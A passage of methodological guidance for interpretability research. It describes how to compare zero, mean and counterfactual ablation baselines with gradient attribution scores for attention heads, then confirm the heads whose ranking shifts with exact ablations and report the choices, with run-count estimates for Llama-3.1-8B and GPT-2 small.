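
Trying all three common baselines takes little extra work, because the same gradient serves for each of them.

1. **Name the intervention.** For pruning, state whether the final model will have nothing in the head's place or a constant in the bias. For circuit analysis, state what information the ablation should remove and what it should leave.
2. **Compute three scores.** Use the clean-run gradient for the zero, mean and counterfactual estimates: −h · g, (m − h) · g and (h′ − h) · g. Treat signs and averaging in the same way for all three.
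3. **List the heads that move.** One simple rule is to pick every head that is in the top 20 for one baseline but not for all three. A large m · g identifies heads whose zero-ablation score depends on a constant.
4. **Run exact ablations.** Use the intervention from step 1 on the heads that moved and on those at the top of its ranking. Add any with a poor reliability score and a few chosen at random, since a gradient can also miss an important head under every baseline. For pruning, ablate the whole selected set together as well, because single-head scores miss interactions.
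5. **Report the choices.** Give the baseline, the reference data and how the mean treats token positions, where the gradient was taken, and whether the scores use absolute values.

For Llama-3.1-8B, three top-20 lists contain at most 60 different heads. Ablating each one on 100 prompts takes up to 6,000 runs, compared with 102,400 for every head in the model. For GPT-2 small, the full set takes only 14,400 runs, so it may be simpler to ablate every head exactly.

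The report in step 5 can be as short as this: "We ranked heads by the absolute first-order effect of mean-ablation on the logit difference, averaged over 200 IOI prompts. We computed the means over all token positions in 10,000 passages of web text and took the gradients from the clean run."
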